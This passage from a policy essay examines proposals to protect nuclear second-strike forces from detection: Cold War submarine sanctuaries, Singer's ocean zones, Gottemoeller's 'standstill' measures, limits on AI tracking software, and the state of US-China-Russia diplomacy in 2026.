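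China has the same fear about American sensors. Ryan Martinson describes an article by Chinese naval officers who complain that the United States is seeking "unilateral transparency" underwater and that its surveillance undermines China's sea-based deterrent. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that if the United States hunted China's attack submarines, China might think its missile submarines were the target. A conventional naval war could therefore threaten China's second-strike force even if the United States did not intend it to.

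### Cold War plans for submarine sanctuaries

In 1972 the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed sanctuaries, large areas of ocean where one side's missile submarines could patrol and the other side's antisubmarine forces could not go. He thought the submarines were probably safe enough already, but that an agreement would calm exaggerated fears of a breakthrough in detection and keep the submarines from being gradually destroyed in a conventional war. A submarine traveling to its sanctuary in wartime could sail on the surface or tow a buoy that identified it.

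*SSBN Survivability* (Hayes 1982), a thesis by a US Navy officer, examined this idea and four related ones: a ban on attack submarines trailing missile submarines with active sonar, a limit on the number of attack submarines, a ban on large fixed active sonars, and a ban on testing missile warheads designed to explode deep underwater. Active sonar can track even a very quiet submarine, and a pursuing crew that wants to be ready to fire may not mind being heard. A ban on active trailing would be fairly easy to monitor, because the submarine being followed would hear the pulses. It would not restrict passive trailing, which the crew being followed may never notice.

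In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to restrict where both sides' missile submarines could patrol. The White House replied that a smaller patrol area would make American submarines more vulnerable. Garwin's plan would not have confined them, but Hayes thought it still offered the United States little. Soviet forces could not find American submarines anyway, and the Soviet Union already kept many of its own in defended waters that a treaty would make off limits to American forces. He also worried that Norway and Japan might see a Soviet sanctuary near their coasts as an American retreat.

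The US Navy also planned to attack the submarines that a sanctuary would protect. In 1986 its chief, Admiral James Watkins, wrote that American forces would destroy Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, to shift the nuclear balance and help end the war on good terms. In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, Perse (1986) reviewed official statements since 1970 and found that they had long implied the same. The statements also indicated that American forces could not reliably tell attack submarines from missile submarines, which would have made it hard to spare the missile submarines.

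Linton Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine commander, made the case against sanctuaries in 1993, after a senior Russian commander revived the idea. He gave three reasons:

- No prudent planner could count on destroying all, or even most, of Russia's missile submarines.
- Hunters would sink them one at a time over days or weeks. Unlike an attack on missile silos, this would never force Russia to choose between using its weapons at once and losing them.
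- Peacetime patrols near Russia helped the United States understand Russian operations, and so reduced the risk of misreading them in a crisis.

The second argument depends on the hunters working slowly. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were and having an attack submarine trailing each one at sea. He believed the United States could have done something "quite serious" to them at very short notice. If he was right, Moscow might have lost much of its Pacific force in hours. The 1992 collision between an American and a Russian submarine near Murmansk, the subject of the article Brooks was responding to, is a counterexample to his third argument.

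The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018) argues that the essential elements of the Cold War proposals for protected waters still have merit, because Russian missile submarines are patrolling more often and drawing more attention from American attack submarines.

### Singer's three zones

The physicist Clifford Singer (2017) proposed a more elaborate scheme, mainly to identify the source of an attack. When several countries have nuclear-armed submarines in the same ocean, a government may not know who fired a missile and could retaliate against the wrong country. Singer would divide the oceans so that a launch from a given area could not have come from certain countries.

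| Zone | Whose nuclear-armed submarines may patrol | What other countries agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Special oceanographic zone, near the coast | The adjacent nuclear power's | No military naval operations, and no collecting data that would help find submarines |
| Exclusive patrol zone, farther out | The same country's | No tracking or trailing of its missile submarines; ships with only conventional weapons may enter |
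| Nuclear-weapons-free zone, between countries' patrol zones | Nobody's | No nuclear-armed vessels |

China's coastal zone might be the South China Sea, and America's the Gulf of Mexico. "Picket lines" of underwater sensors would mark the boundaries, with international monitoring of the outer ones. If a patrol zone were a circle with a radius of 500 nautical miles, its boundary would be about 3,100 nautical miles long. Covering it would take about 310 sensor positions if each sensor could detect a submarine 5 nautical miles away, or about 3,100 if quieter submarines cut that range to half a nautical mile. The picket lines would therefore depend on the same detection technology that worries the submarines' owners.

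Each submarine would also carry a sealed inertial navigation system, which works out its position by measuring every turn and acceleration since a known starting point. The system would periodically release enough information to show that the submarine had not entered a forbidden zone, but not enough to target it. The simplest message would be a coded yes or no. Inspectors would monitor ports to check that the device was genuine and still in place, and both sides would have to trust that it could neither falsify the submarine's position nor secretly reveal it.

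The signal could give away the submarine's position, so Singer suggests sending it from a drone that has first traveled along an undisclosed path. Suppose the drone and the submarine each travel at 5 knots for ten hours before the drone transmits. An enemy that located the signal would know only that the submarine was within 100 nautical miles of it, an area of about 31,000 square nautical miles. A hunter would have to search the same area 20 hours after losing contact with a submarine moving at that speed. Singer thinks a submarine at full speed might have to report as often as once a day, and each report would give hunters a new starting point. Tightly focused transmissions through a chain of relays would be harder to trace.

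Reporting less often would be safer. The device would still record any violation, and the other side would learn of it later. But a late report would not help a government that had just been attacked decide whom to retaliate against. The navigation record is therefore useful mainly for Singer's purpose. An agreement meant only to protect submarines could, as Garwin proposed, keep hunters out of an area without requiring the submarines to stay in it.

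### How much a protected zone would help

An enemy knows where to look for submarines that are confined to a zone. If an agreement confined American submarines to a tenth of the ocean they now use, the same forces could search all of it in a tenth of the time. Russia and China would give up much less, because their submarines already stay mostly in a few known seas.

A protected zone would also have to be large, because an attacker might bombard the whole of a small one instead of searching it. Hayes cites a calculation that if the Soviet Union had located 17 American submarines to within 15 nautical miles, it could have covered everywhere they might have reached an hour later with about 150 one-megaton warheads. At the same spacing, it would take roughly 7,000 warheads to cover a zone of a million square nautical miles, about the size of the South China Sea. A zone a tenth that size would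 take about 700, nearly half of what New START allowed each side to deploy. Smaller warheads would be needed in greater numbers.

A zone would mainly help by preventing trailing in peacetime. If hunters had to wait 300 nautical miles away, they would need 15 hours at 20 knots to arrive, and would then have to begin a search. The delay would protect submarines well against a sudden attack, but less well in a long war, when the hunters would have time to search and would probably ignore the agreement.

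Enforcement would be harder, because the owner of a sanctuary can patrol it but has to detect intruders that are trying to stay hidden. A country with excellent sensors could do this but would also be well placed to defend its submarines without an agreement, while one with poor sensors would need the agreement more and be less able to check it. Hayes expected that a country that detected an intruder would still struggle to prove the intrusion if the other side denied it.

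He thought Washington might accept one limited arrangement, which he called "half a sanctuary." The United States would keep its anti-submarine forces out of an area such as the Kara Sea, in the Russian Arctic, without restricting its own missile submarines. He thought it would want a significant Soviet concession on another weapon in return. But the Soviet Union might not have offered much, since it already felt fairly confident of defending those waters, and ice covers the Kara Sea for most of the year.

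## Agreements to restrain the search for both kinds of force

An agreement that protected only launchers or only submarines would leave the other exposed. Gottemoeller has made the fullest proposal for agreements to cover both. In 2021 she predicted that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would all lose the ability to hide their second-strike forces at about the same time, 20 to 25 years later. She calls this the "standstill conundrum", because a country might then be unable to respond to a nuclear first strike.

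### Whether countries would lose concealment together

Gottemoeller argues that all five countries are competing for the same sensors and software, and that none will let another stay ahead for long. American companies dominate satellite imaging, but she expects that lead to be brief. She used to doubt that anyone could make the seas transparent, but progress in quantum sensing has made her less sure. She accepts that some countries may be more exposed than others for a while before all reach what she calls "transparency parity".

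If she is right, the five countries have a common interest in an agreement. A country that expects to find its rivals' forces while keeping its own hidden has much less reason to sign one. The evidence so far suggests that exposure would be unequal, because American submarines have the most ocean to hide in and Sanchez's findings give little reason to expect quantum sensors to remove that advantage. But some Americans worry about exposure too. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cite a 2024 Livermore laboratory paper that recommends American road-mobile missiles in case new technology exposes the submarines.

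Gottemoeller suggests that equal exposure might be stabilizing, because a country would gain little by building missiles that its rival could immediately target. But she expects countries to keep all their weapons on high alert. The danger would depend partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose two countries have 200 missiles each, each knows where the other's are, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 180 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 20. If every missile carries four warheads, the attacker can fire 100 missiles, aim two warheads at each target, destroy about 198 and keep 100 in reserve. Both sides then have a strong reason to fire first. A limit on warheads per missile could therefore preserve some stability after concealment had failed, and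 New START inspectors had a procedure for counting the warheads on a missile.

### Promising not to target hidden forces

Gottemoeller first suggests that nuclear states declare a sanctuary for second-strike forces, which means agreeing not to target them. She intends this as a shared principle on which they could build more concrete limits.

Nobody could directly check a promise not to target launchers, because targeting plans are secret and easy to change. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but either could have restored the old targets within minutes. A country could also keep the promise while continuing to track the launchers, and so have the information ready if it later decided to target them.

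Governments would also find it hard to agree on which weapons to protect. Gottemoeller notes that American submarine missiles and Russian mobile missiles are accurate enough to use in a first strike. Each government would be promising not to target weapons that might be used to attack it.

India and Pakistan have a narrower sanctuary, a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, such as reactors and fuel plants. They exchange lists of the sites every January and have done so through several military crises, so even bitter rivals can maintain such a rule. But the agreement works because each side tells the other where the sites are, which would expose forces that rely on hiding. A sanctuary for hidden forces would have to cover a whole class of weapons, or an area large enough to hide in, like the proposed submarine zones.

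A declaration could still affect what armed forces do in public. The US Navy could hardly repeat its 1986 threat against Soviet missile submarines, or practice carrying it out in an exercise, without openly breaking the promise.

### Making forces more predictable

Gottemoeller's next group of measures would reduce surprises. States could exchange information about their second-strike forces, discuss how to keep them survivable, and set up secure links between leaders. They could also agree to let each other defend these forces directly.

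The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for agreed defenses. After an amendment two years later, it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one missile defense site each. The United States built its site beside missile silos in North Dakota, where the interceptors could protect some of its ability to retaliate but not its major cities. Countries could agree to accept air defenses around launcher bases. Satellites could detect most of these defenses, and a country that had them would not have to trust its rival to stop searching for its launchers.

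Exchanges of information are harder to judge. Each side can see whether the other sends its data on time, but not whether the data are complete. A country that discussed survivability frankly would also reveal to its rival which tracking methods it fears most.

Gottemoeller also suggests extending the traditional promise not to interfere with verification satellites to the much larger networks of sensors now in use, which could rule out jamming as a defense for launchers. An agreement might avoid this by protecting only a satellite pass or two each day and leaving countries free to jam the rest. Those passes could be enough for verification, because a count of launchers at a base is useful for weeks, but they would be less useful for targeting, because the location of a moving launcher is out of date within half an hour. Countries would still have to agree on which satellites to protect,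 and jamming the others could interfere with civilian users.

### Limits on technologies and weapons

Gottemoeller's last suggestion is verifiable limits on technologies or weapons, to give states more confidence in a sanctuary. She does not choose particular limits and admits that the history of controlling technology is discouraging. A rival could check some limits much better than others.

| What an agreement might limit | What a rival could check | What could continue in secret |
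|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Their number and orbits | Better analysis of their images |
| Seabed sensors | Cable-laying and some large installations | Placing small sensors without cables |
| Warheads on each missile | A sample of missiles, through inspections | Storing extra warheads to add later |
| Software for recognizing launchers or submarines | Very little | Developing, training and copying it |

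Satellites take years to build and launch, so other countries would have some warning if one side broke a limit on them. Other countries would have no such warning with software, because a government could delete a program in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

Testing the software would create a new problem by exposing secrets on both sides. To find out whether a program could recognize a particular submarine, inspectors would need recordings of that submarine, which its owner keeps secret. The results would show the submarine's owner which hiding methods had failed, which the program's owner would not want to reveal. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that this is a general obstacle to arms control, because the access needed to detect cheating may itself endanger the state under inspection.

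Gottemoeller answers pessimists about negotiation by arguing that the sensors and data analysis that threaten hidden forces will also make agreements easier to verify. This is a good answer for missiles, submarines and satellites, since more frequent images, for example, would make a new launcher factory harder to hide. But it does not solve the problem of inspecting software, and Gottemoeller herself says that the hardware limits in traditional treaties will not be enough to deal with that problem.

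### Narrower measures for AI and autonomous systems

Several other proposals address military AI more broadly and would only partly affect tracking. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), expect autonomous drones to endanger mobile launchers sooner than submarines. They want the United States and Russia to resume the strategic stability talks that Washington suspended after Russia invaded Ukraine, and to include China. The talks could lead to formal or informal "guardrails" on deploying destabilizing technologies, but Klare and Liang do not specify what these would forbid.

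They are more specific about autonomous weapons, for which they want binding rules that would require constant human oversight and make a weapon shut itself off if it lost radio contact with its controllers. The rules are meant to prevent a faulty weapon from attacking nuclear forces by mistake, but they could also hinder tracking. On land, a defender could disable an armed drone by jamming its radio, which is one reason armed forces might reject the idea. At sea, an armed underwater drone would have to stay near the surface or tow an antenna, because radio hardly penetrates water. The rules would not cover an unarmed drone that only followed a submarine and reported its position.

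In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to keep encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft from escalating. Countries would notify each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and share information about them. If an American drone collided with a Chinese missile submarine, for example, Washington would have an established way to explain what had happened.

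China might not believe the explanation. Horowitz points out that it is hard to show a software failure was an accident, and that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. Sharing more information would help, but it could reveal a system's capabilities or let a rival improve its own systems. He thinks it would be easiest to share methods that make systems safer without making them more capable, such as the coded locks on nuclear weapons, although he is unsure how this would work for AI. The agreement would make tracking less likely to cause an accidental war but would not reduce tracking.

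Su and colleagues think that states are unlikely to accept outright bans on military AI capabilities, because they want the advantages. They suggest rules for behavior instead, based on the 1972 agreement and a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. They also recommend:

- talks on the safe conduct of autonomous systems underwater, which could build on a voluntary 2014 code for encounters at sea that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined
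- hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly useful for India and Pakistan
- steps to ensure that uncrewed vehicles never carry nuclear weapons or target nuclear infrastructure

A rule against targeting nuclear infrastructure comes closest to Gottemoeller's sanctuary. Rules for behavior are easier to check than limits on software when the other side can see or hear the behavior, such as a drone passing close to a submarine. But a Chinese crew would have no way of noticing one of Su and colleagues' examples of provocative activity, a test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI to process sonar data as a way of tracking Chinese submarines.

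In November 2026, Perry World House (2026), the University of Pennsylvania center that Horowitz directs, announced a project to identify measures on AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and Washington might accept. The center doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers. It also argues that the worry about AI outpacing agreements is exaggerated, since armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Because AI has commercial origins, some testing standards are already public, and an agreement could refer to them. Both arguments are weaker for tracking. Analysts don't have to wait for a new weapon before running better software on images they already receive, and the most important test, of how well the software finds real launchers, is likely to be secret.

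### Why the leading country might refuse

Lieber and Press favor better American counterforce over restraint. In their 2017 article, they argue that better counterforce could discourage weaker nuclear states from starting or escalating a war, and could limit the damage if deterrence failed. They recognize that it might provoke an arms race. But they expect the United States to build better sensors for conventional war anyway, so they think that by holding back it would give up options and gain little.

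This argument is strongest for equipment with many uses, such as radar satellites and sonar. A navy needs anti-submarine warfare to protect its carriers and supply ships from attack submarines. The argument is weaker for activities aimed only at second-strike forces, such as practicing attacks on missile submarines. The United States could give those up and lose little in a conventional war.

Even Gottemoeller wants the United States to keep up in the technologies that threaten hidden forces. She warns that falling behind would leave American forces exposed while other countries' forces were not. That aim makes her proposal harder to carry out, because each country's effort to keep up gives the others more reason to doubt its restraint.

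She does offer the leading country a reason to negotiate, since its lead may not last. The history of missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, supports her. The United States began deploying them in 1970, before the Soviet Union had any, and the arms control agreements of 1972 did not restrict them. Within a few years the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on larger missiles, and American officials began to fear that their own silos were vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. Limits on tracking software would be harder to verify than limits on MIRVs, because a country can test much of the software in secret, whereas the two sides could have watched for MIRV flight tests.

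### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have made more progress on who decides to launch nuclear weapons than on how countries search for them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and did not limit tracking. Horowitz's proposed agreement on human control would explicitly leave countries free to use AI to watch each other's nuclear forces.

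Even endorsing human control has been contentious. Su and colleagues report that the United States dropped a sentence about it from a 2023 declaration on military AI because officials from countries without nuclear weapons objected. Some feared the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

Traditional arms control has weakened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup. The expiry ended the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers and its ban on interfering with the satellites that verified them. In May 2026 a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document.

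Xi and President Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026, but the agreements reported from the summit do not restrict the tracking of second-strike nuclear forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. It reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would also hold talks on advanced AI, with a first meeting due by November. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that disputes over Taiwan and technology remained unresolved. The new channel could help if an autonomous drone caused an incident near a missile submarine.

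On November 19, Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or tracking. But the dialogue would give the three countries a place to discuss the subject, as Gottemoeller, Klare and Liang have urged them to do.

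No published agreement in force specifically restricts the search for second-strike forces. Some general rules limit where countries can search. International law bans spy flights through another country's airspace, and the law of the sea forbids foreign ships from collecting information that harms a coastal country's security while passing within 12 nautical miles of its coast. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor but allows listening devices. The Incidents at Sea Agreement permits surveillance but requires ships watching the other side's ships to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
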